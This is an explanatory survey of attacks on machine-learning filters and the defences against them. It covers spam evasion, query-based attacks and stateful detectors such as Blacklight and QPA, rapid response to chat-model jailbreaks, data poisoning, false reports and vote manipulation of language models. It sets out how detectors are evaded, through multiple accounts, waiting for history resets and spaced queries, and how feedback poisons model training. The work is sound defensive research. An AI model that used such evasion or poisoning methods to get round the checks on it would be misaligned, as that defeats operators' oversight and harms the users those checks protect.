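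A mail system can see the sending machine's internet address as soon as a message arrives, and many systems check it against blocklists of addresses that have sent spam. Kanich and colleagues compared how much mail Storm's workers delivered before and after their addresses appeared on one such list. The delivery rate fell at most mail domains, although filters that had learned to recognise the text may have contributed. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

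About 31,000 workers sent the pharmacy campaign, and the researchers estimate that Storm could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 more computers a day while it was spreading. At the upper rate, it could have replaced all of those workers in four days. A spammer can also send through ordinary webmail accounts, so that the mail comes from a server no one wants to block. In an informal check in September 2009, Pitsillidis and colleagues found that about 16% of the spam at one busy mail server came from servers with a good reputation, and nearly half of that 16% came from a single webmail provider.

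Sender authentication adds a way to identify senders that does not depend on the machine they use. With SPF and DomainKeys, which Pitsillidis and colleagues describe, a receiving server can check whether the sending server is allowed to send mail for a domain, and then record how much spam and how much legitimate mail each domain sends. Authentication also makes lists of permitted bulk senders safer. DCC users can permit a newsletter by its sender address, but without authentication a spammer could forge that address as easily as Storm's templates filled in made-up ones.

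A spammer can authenticate a newly registered domain, so authentication does not show that anyone wants the mail. But a new domain has no history, and a receiving provider can limit how much mail it accepts from unknown domains or refuse unauthenticated bulk mail. The spammer then has to either build a good record for each domain, which takes time, and lose that record when the spam starts, or use a webmail account and rely on the webmail provider's record. Mail from a webmail account passes the authentication check, but the check shows the receiving server only that the mail came from a well-known provider. The webmail provider is much better placed to stop the spam, because it can identify and close the accounts that sent it.

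## Searching for a mistake through many similar queries

A spammer can replace a draft that the filter catches with a different one, but an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified has to keep altering that picture until the classifier's output changes. Unguided changes can take a very long time, so the attacker uses each output to choose the next change.

### Why the queries are so similar

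A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. If the service returns a score, an attacker can raise one number slightly and check whether the correct label's score falls. Testing every number separately would take 3,072 queries for a single step, so practical attacks change many numbers at random and average the results. Both methods work only if the pictures being compared are nearly the same, because the attacker couldn't tell which of several large differences had changed the score.

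When the service returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, so the attacker first has to find the boundary where the label flips. Suppose the classifier labels one picture "dog" and another "cat". The attacker submits an equal blend of the two, and the returned label shows which half of the range between them contains the boundary. Halving the range ten times in this way locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original range. Near that point, tiny changes do flip the label, so the attacker can learn which ones bring the picture closer to the original dog while the classifier still labels it "cat".

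Chen and colleagues ran two attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, each aiming for one chosen wrong label. The Boundary attack, which moves along the decision boundary in small steps, needed about 14,700 queries per picture on average. NES, which estimates the best direction from random samples, needed about 325,000. Both always succeeded without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range.

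An attacker who searches offline on a substitute model leaves no such trail, but the result is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues prepared altered pictures on a substitute, the target mislabelled between 59% and 74% of them but gave only 19% the label the attacker wanted. The researchers then retrained the target on pictures altered to fool several other models, a defence called ensemble adversarial training. The two success rates fell to about 15% and 1%.

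As with other adversarial training, the error rate on unaltered pictures rose, here from 7.8% to 14.6%. So the model now misclassified altered pictures about as often as unaltered ones.

### One history per account

The detector that Chen and colleagues propose keeps a temporary history of each account's queries. For each query, it stores 256 numbers computed by a small neural network, called an encoder, instead of the picture itself. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar numbers for a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened version of it, and different numbers for unrelated pictures. For every new query, the detector finds the 50 closest entries in the account's history and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and the operator closes the account.

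Because the detector averages, a few similar pictures are not enough to trigger it. Averaging over more entries would allow a more generous threshold but delay detection, since the detector can't test a query until the history contains that many earlier ones. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures if someone submitted all of them in random order.

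They also tested attackers who disguise each query, for example by changing its brightness, and hope that the label stays the same. In the most effective version, the attacker trained a neural network to produce the disguises. A hybrid attack sent widely spaced queries, trained a substitute on the answers and finished the search offline. (It aimed for the likeliest wrong label, which is easier than a random one.)

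| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Queries per success | Detections per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, brightness changed | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, learned disguises | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Hybrid with a substitute | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector clears the history after each detection, so it can trigger at most once every 51 queries. In the first three rows, it triggered almost that often. The learned disguises reduced the rate to about once every 138 queries. They worked much better against a simpler detector, which compared raw pixels and triggered only 12 times per successful attack.

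If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account could wait for the history to expire before every query that would trigger the detector. Producing one altered picture would take 97 such waits, or more than a year. If the service instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send filler queries to push out the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500 per picture at the price Google then charged for image recognition, compared with $20 without the detector. Both estimates favor the attacker by assuming that they know which queries will trigger the detector.

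An attacker with many accounts does not need to wait, because each new account starts with an empty history and the attacker can use it to continue from where the last one stopped. The detector does not evaluate an account's first 50 queries, so an attacker with 295 accounts could complete an average Boundary attack without being detected.

More efficient attacks also need fewer accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran six attacks against this detector in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) and succeeded at least 98% of the time. The attacks took 67 to 1,063 queries on average and used 2 to 21 accounts, or roughly one account per 50 queries. Some had an easier task than the attacks in the table because they used scores or accepted any wrong label. Still, a detector that makes an attacker use one account per 50 queries offers little protection against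 an attack that needs only 100 queries.

Closing an account after one detection can also lock out innocent users. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of queries independently, someone who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The true risk for unrelated pictures is probably lower, because a history of 1,000 pictures contains fewer close neighbours than the 50,000 used to set the threshold. But people also upload bursts of nearly identical photographs, which the test did not include. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate.

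### One store for all accounts

Switching accounts no longer helps the attacker if the detector compares each query with earlier queries from all users. This requires a much larger store of queries, so the comparison has to be fast. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the encoder with fingerprints.

Blacklight first rounds the numbers in a picture to coarse steps, which removes very small changes. It then puts the rounded numbers in one row and computes a checksum for every overlapping run of 20 consecutive numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs. The 50 largest checksums form the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query, Blacklight treats the new query as part of an attack.

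Changing one number affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same after a small edit. Blacklight mixes a secret random value into the checksums so an attacker cannot calculate which runs the fingerprint will contain. Comparing a query with 100,000 stored fingerprints took a few milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. They ran five kinds of attack, each with a limit of 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. In most attacks, it recognised at least 95% of the queries, and the first it recognised was usually between the second and the seventh. The Boundary attack was harder to recognise because it starts from a picture far from its goal. Blacklight first detected it after 19 to 48 queries and, on the three datasets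 of smaller pictures, recognised only 62% to 69% of its queries. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers also compared Blacklight with the detector that Chen and colleagues had built:

| | Per-account detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 1.0–1.8% | 69–99.6% |
| Queries before the first detection | 52–54 | 2–28 |
| Attacks that succeed if the service only rejects detected queries | 78–100% | 0% |

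The comparison in the first and last rows is somewhat unfair to the older detector. It can flag at most one query in 51, just under 2%, because its designers expected the operator to close the account after each detection. The comparison is reasonable if accounts are free for the attacker, as Li and colleagues assume.

Blacklight clears its store regularly, for example once a day, so an attacker can pause after each rejection and continue the next day. In the researchers' simulations, the fastest attack on one picture needed 1,092 daily resets on average, or about three years.

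A service with a shared store shouldn't ban users just because their query matches a stored one. If two strangers upload the same popular photograph, the second upload matches the first, though neither person has done anything wrong. An attacker could also upload popular pictures first to get other people banned. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting the query and leaving the account open. Rejecting queries works only if the detector recognises most of the attack's queries, because the attacker can still learn from those that get through.

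False matches matter more as the store grows. Feng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.2% for Blacklight's default settings on about a million small photographs. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 pictures would have about two rejected on average and an 86% chance of at least one rejection. Most users would tolerate two failed uploads in a thousand, but not losing their account over a false match.

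For exact copies, the service could avoid these rejections by returning its stored answer.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector that stops existing attacks may fail against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. Li and colleagues tried several such changes themselves, including added noise, rotations and larger steps. Some of the attacks produced a misclassified picture, but Blacklight detected all of those that did. (In these tests the attacks were allowed to continue after a detection.)

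Feng and colleagues argue that each rejection or ban reveals something about which queries a detector treats as similar. They tested stronger adaptive attackers that use this information against Blacklight and two other detectors that reject queries. PIHA fingerprints coarse patterns in a blurred copy of a picture, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among six attacks, each run on 100 inputs. The ordinary attacks stopped at the first detection.

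| Detector and dataset | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight, celebrity faces | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA, celebrity faces | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

The upper figures matter more because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. In every row, at least one adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The most successful one against Blacklight took about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10 and 10,600 on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 at the prices of online services. Even an ordinary attack succeeded against the malware detector 91% of the time.

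Making Blacklight stricter helped only a little. Feng and colleagues widened its definition of a match until the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Some of the same researchers' other work helps explain why stricter settings have a limited effect. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on how many attack queries a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each feature of a query to the nearest whole number and reports an attack if the result matches an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β. With a single feature and a false-positive rate of α, the detection rate is at most

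1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − α)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first bracket is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. At α = 0.1%, the detection rate can be at most 68% when β is 0.5, and 38% when β is 1. Raising α all the way to 10% increases the first limit only to 71%. In this model the operator gains very little by accepting more false positives, while the attacker gains a lot by spacing the queries more widely.

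For several features, Hooda and colleagues raise the first bracket to the power of the number of features, which gives the probability that the noise changes every rounded feature. Changing one feature is enough to avoid an exact match, so their upper limit on the detection rate is correct but much too high. With ten features and β = 0.5, their limit is almost 100%, while the model's real limit is about 2%. Actual detectors accept partial matches and have detection rates well above 2%.

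A more general version of the result also accounts for how different innocent queries are from one another. The more they differ, the more widely the detector can search for matches without flagging them.

Wide spacing also has a drawback for the attacker, because distant samples give a poorer estimate of which change will fool the classifier. Using samples of random noise, Hooda and colleagues confirmed for Blacklight and PIHA that more widely spaced queries were harder to detect at the same false-positive rate, and that the directions estimated from them were less useful. They did not run complete attacks in this study, but the table above suggests that, for most of the attacks, there is a range of distances wide enough to avoid detection and still close enough to learn from.

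### Judging the whole sequence

Blacklight looks for one close match, so an attacker can evade it by keeping each query just far enough from every earlier one. The attack may still contain hundreds of queries that resemble one another more than unrelated pictures do. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector, QPA, that adds up these weaker similarities.

QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more similar than innocent queries normally are. These links gradually join related queries into graphs. The detector adds up the similarities in each graph and uses a statistical test to find unusually high totals. If 500 queries each have a similarity of 0.2 to the earlier query they are linked to, the total is about 100, whereas two innocent copies of a photograph add up to 1 at most. A neural network then analyzes the shape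 of each suspicious graph. In a typical attack, many queries surround one picture, then many surround a slightly altered version of it, and so on.

In tests on four image datasets, QPA recognised an average of 96% of queries from six ordinary attacks, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. It wrongly flagged at most 0.18% of innocent queries in any test. Blacklight's false-positive rate was similar except in one test on handwritten digits, where it reached 13%.

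Blacklight's results also depended heavily on the attack. In a later test, it recognised only 3% of the Boundary attack's queries on ImageNet, although its designers had reported 95% for the same attack and dataset. One likely reason is that the designers' attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success in the later test.

Li and colleagues tested QPA against the adaptive attacks that Feng and colleagues had developed. They report that the attacks had an average success rate of 4.08% against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. This is a large improvement, but those attacks were designed to avoid individual matches. An attacker who knew about QPA would try to break up the graph instead, and might do better.

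QPA also reacts more slowly, needing about 20 queries on average to detect an ordinary attack, compared with about five for Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had found that one attack with randomly rotated and shifted queries succeeded on a third of CIFAR-10 pictures despite Blacklight, taking about two queries on average. A detector that relies on the shape of a long sequence would probably miss such short attacks.

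Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add evidence from the classifier's soft labels, the probabilities it assigns to all the classes. The operator can see these even if the service returns only the most likely label. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the soft labels should show a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a surveillance camera, which sends many similar frames that don't depend on the classifier's answers.

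One detector first looks for groups of similar queries, using randomly chosen parts of each picture that the attacker cannot predict. It then checks the soft labels of each group for a pattern over time. The second check removes many false alarms, so the first can use a looser definition of similarity and catch queries that differ more from one another.

Lee and colleagues report that the detector found up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. These appear to be rates for whole sequences of queries. If so, the 6% is not comparable with Blacklight's 0.1%, which is a rate for single queries. Lee and colleagues also report that the detector withstood the adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues.

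The camera example may be too optimistic. If someone walks slowly into view, the soft labels will also change gradually, and the detector would have to distinguish this pattern from an attacker's.

### When a flagged query costs more

Most of these studies report how many queries an attack needs. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this count is misleading because a query the system flags is worse for the attacker than one it accepts. A site that screens uploads for pornography may suspend an account over one flagged picture, even if the picture resembles no earlier query.

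Suppose an attacker wants to find where the filter's boundary falls in a series of 1,000 increasingly explicit versions of a picture. Repeatedly halving the range takes ten queries, of which the filter flags about five. Starting at the harmless end and moving one version at a time takes about 500 queries on average, but the filter flags only the last. If each query costs 0.15 cents and each flagged query also loses the attacker a $5 account, halving costs about $25, while the slow method costs less than $6 despite using 50 times as many queries.

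The slow method also produces 500 very similar pictures, a pattern that stateful detection is designed to detect. A service that both penalises flagged content and compares queries therefore makes it harder for an attacker to have fewer queries flagged by sending more similar ones, or the reverse.

CIFAR-10 has no forbidden class, so a benchmark that counts queries counts a "cat" answer the same as a "dog" answer. The number of detections that Chen and colleagues report better reflects an attacker's actual costs. Feng and colleagues' estimate of $1 to $18 covers only the price of queries, and the cost would be higher if the service closed accounts after repeated rejections.

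### From image tests to mail and chat

Spammers can run similar searches against mail filters, such as the search for good words that Lowd and Meek studied. A provider that compared a spammer's test messages would find long runs of near-duplicates. But results from image tests don't show how often this comparison would catch spammers, or how many innocent senders it would flag.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for images and left language to future work, and Chen and colleagues note that other kinds of input would need their own encoder. An attacker also cannot change text in arbitrarily small steps, as they can with an image's brightness, because each edit replaces at least a character and often a word. But the attacker can paraphrase the text, which would defeat a fingerprint like Blacklight's.

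Innocent traffic is a bigger problem for mail and chat, which contain far more harmless repetition than the unrelated photographs used in most image tests. If 10% of innocent prompts matched earlier ones, rejecting every match would give a false-positive rate at least 100 times the one Li and colleagues measured for Blacklight on images. The trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe is also less favourable with text, because innocent queries are more alike.

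Attackers on mail and chat services can also often switch to a different input, but all of these detectors are designed for attackers who keep returning to the same one. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their detector would not detect the search in a test set attack, because the probes are unrelated. It could still detect the copies sent afterwards, but only once an account had sent 50 of them.

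In chat, even queries that adapt to earlier answers are weak evidence of an attack. People routinely reword a question when the first answer is poor, and a programmer testing a prompt may send hundreds of slightly different versions in an afternoon. These queries, like an attacker's, are similar to one another and depend on earlier answers. The operator would have to look at what the prompts ask for to tell ordinary users from attackers.

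## Updating a filter during an attack, and attacks on its feedback

An attacker who finds a mistake without triggering a detector can exploit it only while the model keeps making it. The operator can stop the attack by changing the model. Goodfellow argues for dynamic models, whose decisions keep changing during deployment, so that the model may no longer make a mistake the attacker has found.

Developers usually train a model, test it and then leave it unchanged while people use it. Goodfellow explains that they do this because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model, and nobody can yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing good models. He still thinks developers have to stop leaving deployed models unchanged, but he expects a successful defence to need other components as well, so a study that adds only one component may find no benefit.

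He suggests combining updates with three other measures. A changing model must still classify ordinary inputs correctly, which limits how much its decisions can vary, so the first measure is for it to abstain on inputs close to the boundary between two classes. The second is to get fresh labels for suspicious inputs, because updates require correct labels. The third is to limit access so that attackers don't find mistakes faster than updates remove them.

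If a filter misses one spam message in 1,000, a spammer who can test 1,000 messages an hour finds a new mistake every hour on average. If the operator fixes each mistake three minutes after the spammer starts using it, the spammer has a working message for three minutes in every 63, or about 5% of the time. Limiting the spammer to 100 tests an hour reduces this to 0.5%.

A spammer can get around filter updates by collecting messages that the filter wrongly lets through before the campaign starts. Blocking one of them leaves the rest usable, and replacing the whole model may not help much. When Amich and colleagues replaced a CIFAR-10 image classifier, only about a fifth of the collected misclassified images stopped working.

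### How response time limits the damage

If a spammer sends a million copies of a message evenly over ten hours, about 1,667 go out every minute. An operator who blocks the message after three minutes lets about 5,000 copies through, or 0.5% of the campaign. The result is much worse if the spammer can send everything in ten minutes:

| Time until the block | Delivered, campaign of ten hours | Delivered, campaign of ten minutes |
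|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sending 60 times faster requires more machines or accounts, so limiting how much each sender can send gives the operator more time to respond.

A fast block can also make an attack unprofitable without making the filter more accurate. The spammer in the earlier cost example spent $10 on average to find a message that got through and earned $100 from a million copies. A block after 5,000 copies would cut those earnings to 50 cents. To deliver a million copies at the original pace, the spammer would need 200 such messages, which would cost about $2,000 to find.

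Some attacks speed up as they go. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a phishing attack that began with messages from a small set of Facebook accounts. The messages linked to a page that stole login details, and the attacker used the stolen accounts to send more messages. Facebook's system detected the attack in the eighth hour, after which the volume fell. If the volume doubles every hour, detecting the attack an hour earlier roughly halves the total number of messages.

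Stein and colleagues therefore consider speed more important than accuracy in some cases. They would rather have a false-positive rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a rate of 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This makes sense for a narrow rule that applies only to messages resembling the attack, but it would be a poor choice for a rule that applied to everything. Facebook's system made 25 billion checks a day in March 2011, 1% of which is 250 million.

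### Blocks, rules and retraining

The fastest response is to block the fingerprint of a known bad message. This takes effect within seconds and affects only messages that match, but the attacker can evade it by changing the text. A rule covers more variants. One example from Stein and colleagues sends a message to the spam folder if it contains a link and gets high scores from two classifiers, one for fake accounts and one for bad links. Retraining the model takes longer but may catch variants that nobody has written a rule for. It can also change the model's decisions about unrelated messages, so it needs more testing.

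Facebook's engineers could add rules and models without restarting the system. Simple counters, such as the number of times people had posted a link in the past hour, updated within about 15 milliseconds, while programs that analysed the activity logs took five to ten seconds. Some figures, such as the number of different users who had posted a link, were calculated daily. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 oversaw the system, which could learn in real time and act without their approval.

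Attackers respond to updates too. Early phishing messages on Facebook had predictable subject lines, which the system learned to filter. The attackers then inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports and the senders' IP addresses, which forced the attackers to send through botnets and proxies. Stein and colleagues conclude that defenders should rely on features that are hard for attackers to change, even if other features give a more accurate classifier at first.

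They also try to keep the attacker from noticing the block right away. The person using a suspected phishing account can still see the messages it sends, but the intended victims can't. A spammer who checks delivery from a separate test account would discover this, though that takes an extra account and some effort.

Fuzzy text matching worked well on chain letters, which sometimes grew to 1–5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes. The ordinary users who forwarded them were not trying to evade a filter. Quickly blocking a fingerprint is most useful against that kind of repetition.

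### Rapid response to jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to chat services. They note that some defences against jailbreaks had failed publicly within hours of release. They propose watching for successful jailbreaks and quickly updating the safeguards, instead of trying to block every jailbreak in advance.

The researchers tested three chat models of the time, each behind a classifier that reads prompts before the model does. They ran six published jailbreak methods and gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per method, aimed at different harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. They compared five ways of using these prompts, including automatically written text-matching rules. Retraining the classifier on the generated prompts and on harmless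 ones worked best.

After the defence had seen one example of each method, retraining reduced the success rate of new prompts made with the same methods more than 240-fold. The reduction was more than 15-fold for altered versions of the methods, which the defence had not seen. The text-matching rules also worked well against the original methods but lost more of their effect against the altered ones.

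Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. The retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests without them, and about 1.3% with 1,000 generated prompts per method. One reported jailbreak may therefore be enough to start a useful update, if the operator can produce realistic variants of it.

Even a 15-fold reduction can leave a persistent attacker with good odds. Suppose it lowers the success rate from 30% to 2%, and each new variant succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who tries 100 variants has an 87% chance of at least one success. With a 240-fold reduction, that chance is about 12%.

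The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This result is probably optimistic, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have adapted to that collection. A service with different users could wrongly refuse more prompts.

The method also depends on the operator being able to recognise a successful jailbreak after the chat model has answered. Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, but answers given before the update will already have reached users. The researchers consider the method less suitable when a single answer could cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may design jailbreaks to exploit them. The altered attack methods in their test were fixed in advance,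 so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who studied each update.

### Poisoning a filter through its training mail

A filter that learns from recent traffic also learns from whatever attackers send. Training on deliberately misleading examples is called data poisoning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If a is the share of spam messages that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate messages that do, the basic score is

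a / (a + b)

A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter also adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen. Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the operator correctly labels them as spam, the share of spam with the word rises from 0.02% to about 2%, and the word's score rises to 0.91.

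The attack has less effect on common words. A word that appears in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.37. The attacker therefore gains most from the many rare words, such as names and technical terms.

Nelson and colleagues filled the attack messages with 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups. When these made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's aim was to make the filter so unreliable that people would switch it off and see all the spam.

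The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the training mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, but the attacker could then have split the words among many more messages.

A more selective attacker might want to block one e-mail, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses some of the words in that e-mail and sends spam containing them. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the 20 target e-mails. This attack needs far fewer words and leaves most other mail unaffected.

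The researchers proposed testing each message before training on it. Their program trained small filters with and without the message and compared how many of about 25 legitimate e-mails each filter recognised. Every kind of attack message with a large word list lowered that number by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam lowered it by at most 4.4. The test therefore identified all of these attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

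It failed against the selective attack because the e-mail that the attacker wanted to block had not arrived yet, so it could not be in the test. Testing messages one at a time could also miss a campaign of thousands of messages that each do little harm but together do a lot. The operator would have to test all the similar messages together.

### False reports

Spammers can also try to teach a filter that spam is legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam e-mails as "not spam" in Gmail. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts show that attackers think the method is worth trying, but he doesn't say how far any of them shifted the filter, so they don't show whether it works.

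False reports can also target innocent people. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store ranking. If a mail provider automatically blocked whatever users reported most, attackers could use the same tactic to get a newsletter blocked. Bursztein advises against letting reports lead directly to a penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it, because attackers sometimes promote other people's content to get those people punished or to hide their own content.

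Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. CNN (2016) reports that Tay picked up language from its conversations and was posting hateful messages in less than a day. Users had also found that Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me". A filter on training data would not have stopped this repetition, because the bot could repeat a sentence without learning from it.

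Microsoft suspended Tay's account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. That is about 100 a minute. Unlike individual spam messages, which most people never see, Tay's tweets were public and carried Microsoft's name, so even a small share of offensive ones did damage before the company could respond.

### Votes on language-model answers

Many chat services let users vote answers up or down, and some developers train their models to produce more of the answers that users liked. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether one user could use these votes to teach a model something false. The user cannot write the answers, but can phrase a prompt so that the model sometimes gives the false answer, and then vote for it.

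The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 2,000 votes. Of these, 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. In one test, the attacker claimed that an invented animal called a "wag" was real. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards.

Adding honest votes did little to dilute the attack. In a test with false financial news, 100 of the attacker's votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's votes all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. This implies that an attack is easiest on subjects that few other people ask about.

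The results were much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. With training sets of up to 5,000 votes, the attack on the invented animal and the financial news had no effect on these answers, even when 40% of the votes came from the attacker. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them from the attacker, false answers appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, and appeared in 60% of answers with only 200 malicious votes. The model could already write the insecure version, so the votes only had to make it more common.

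With another training method, the false answer appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of written answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but the difference suggests that the training method matters a lot. Their experiments also left out whatever checks commercial services apply to votes.

Real feedback is often so rare that a few active voters could have a large influence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million messages would receive about 1,000 reactions, and an attacker who reacted to every answer could match that number with 1,000 messages.

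The same work shows how honest feedback can weaken safeguards. Users rarely react positively to a refusal, so a model trained only on their reactions would learn to refuse less often, even when it should refuse. Meta's researchers combined the reactions with two other sources of reward, one of which penalised harmful answers.

Coordinated votes can also distort comparisons between models. Users of Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier could recognise a chosen model from its answers with over 95% accuracy. An attacker can then vote for that model whenever it appears.

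In a simulation based on past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 malicious votes. Casting them took 45,000 prompts, because the model appeared in only a small share of comparisons. The operator could look for accounts that send many prompts, rarely vote and always favour the same model. An attacker could hide this pattern by voting in the other comparisons too.

Those extra votes can help the attacker. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested strategies that use every comparison, including those without the chosen model. In a simulation that already contained about 1.7 million votes, a few hundred new ones were enough to improve a model's rank. Both studies used simulations, and the site's developers told the first study's researchers that they knew of no real attempts. The developers were adding login and a test for automated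 users to their existing limits on voting.

### Limiting what attackers can teach

An operator can give less weight to reports from accounts with no history or a poor one. Facebook used the reputation of people who reported content and limited how often they could report. An attacker can build a good reputation by correctly reporting obvious spam, or use stolen accounts that already have one. Stein and colleagues say that attackers use stolen accounts more carefully than fake ones because stolen accounts are more valuable, so this safeguard at least makes attackers risk something valuable to file false reports.

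Bursztein also recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. If an account's first report counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5, but single reports from 1,000 accounts still count as 1,000. The operator therefore also needs to limit the influence of accounts that seem to belong together, and of many votes on nearly the same content. The limit on similar content matters because Hillel and colleagues found that an attack using a fixed number of votes could work even as honest feedback grew.

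Bursztein recommends that a new classifier pass a test on a "golden dataset", a trusted collection of attacks and ordinary messages, before release. This catches broad damage, such as a filter that starts blocking a third of legitimate mail, but it can easily miss a narrow change. If an attack changes the decision on one message in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the affected messages. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a model scored almost the same on a general test of knowledge and reasoning after learning false claims.

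Comparing the old and new models on live traffic is more likely to reveal a narrow change. The operator can run the new model on the same messages without acting on its decisions, then examine the messages on which the two models disagree. There will be many during an attack, since the update is meant to change decisions on a large campaign, but they will mostly fall into groups of near-duplicates, so a person can check a few from each group. Comparing the new model with one from several months ago also helps, because an attacker might shift the filter by a tenth of a percentage point each week, which would look harmless in any single comparison but add up to about five points in a year.

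Facebook kept a small "holdout" group of users for whom the system recorded a decision but did not act on it. This let engineers check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had marked as unwanted. Without such a group, users can't report whether a block was right, because they never receive the blocked message. However, a holdout group can let many attack messages through. If 1% of users are in the group, a campaign of a million messages delivers 10,000 copies to them, twice as many as all users received in the first three minutes of the earlier example.

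If a bad update gets through anyway, the operator can return to the previous model. Recovery is much easier with a record of which reports went into each version, because the operator can remove the false ones and retrain. Returning to an old model also brings back its mistakes, including the one the attacker was using. Emergency blocks and rules should therefore be separate from the model, so that they stay in place when it changes.

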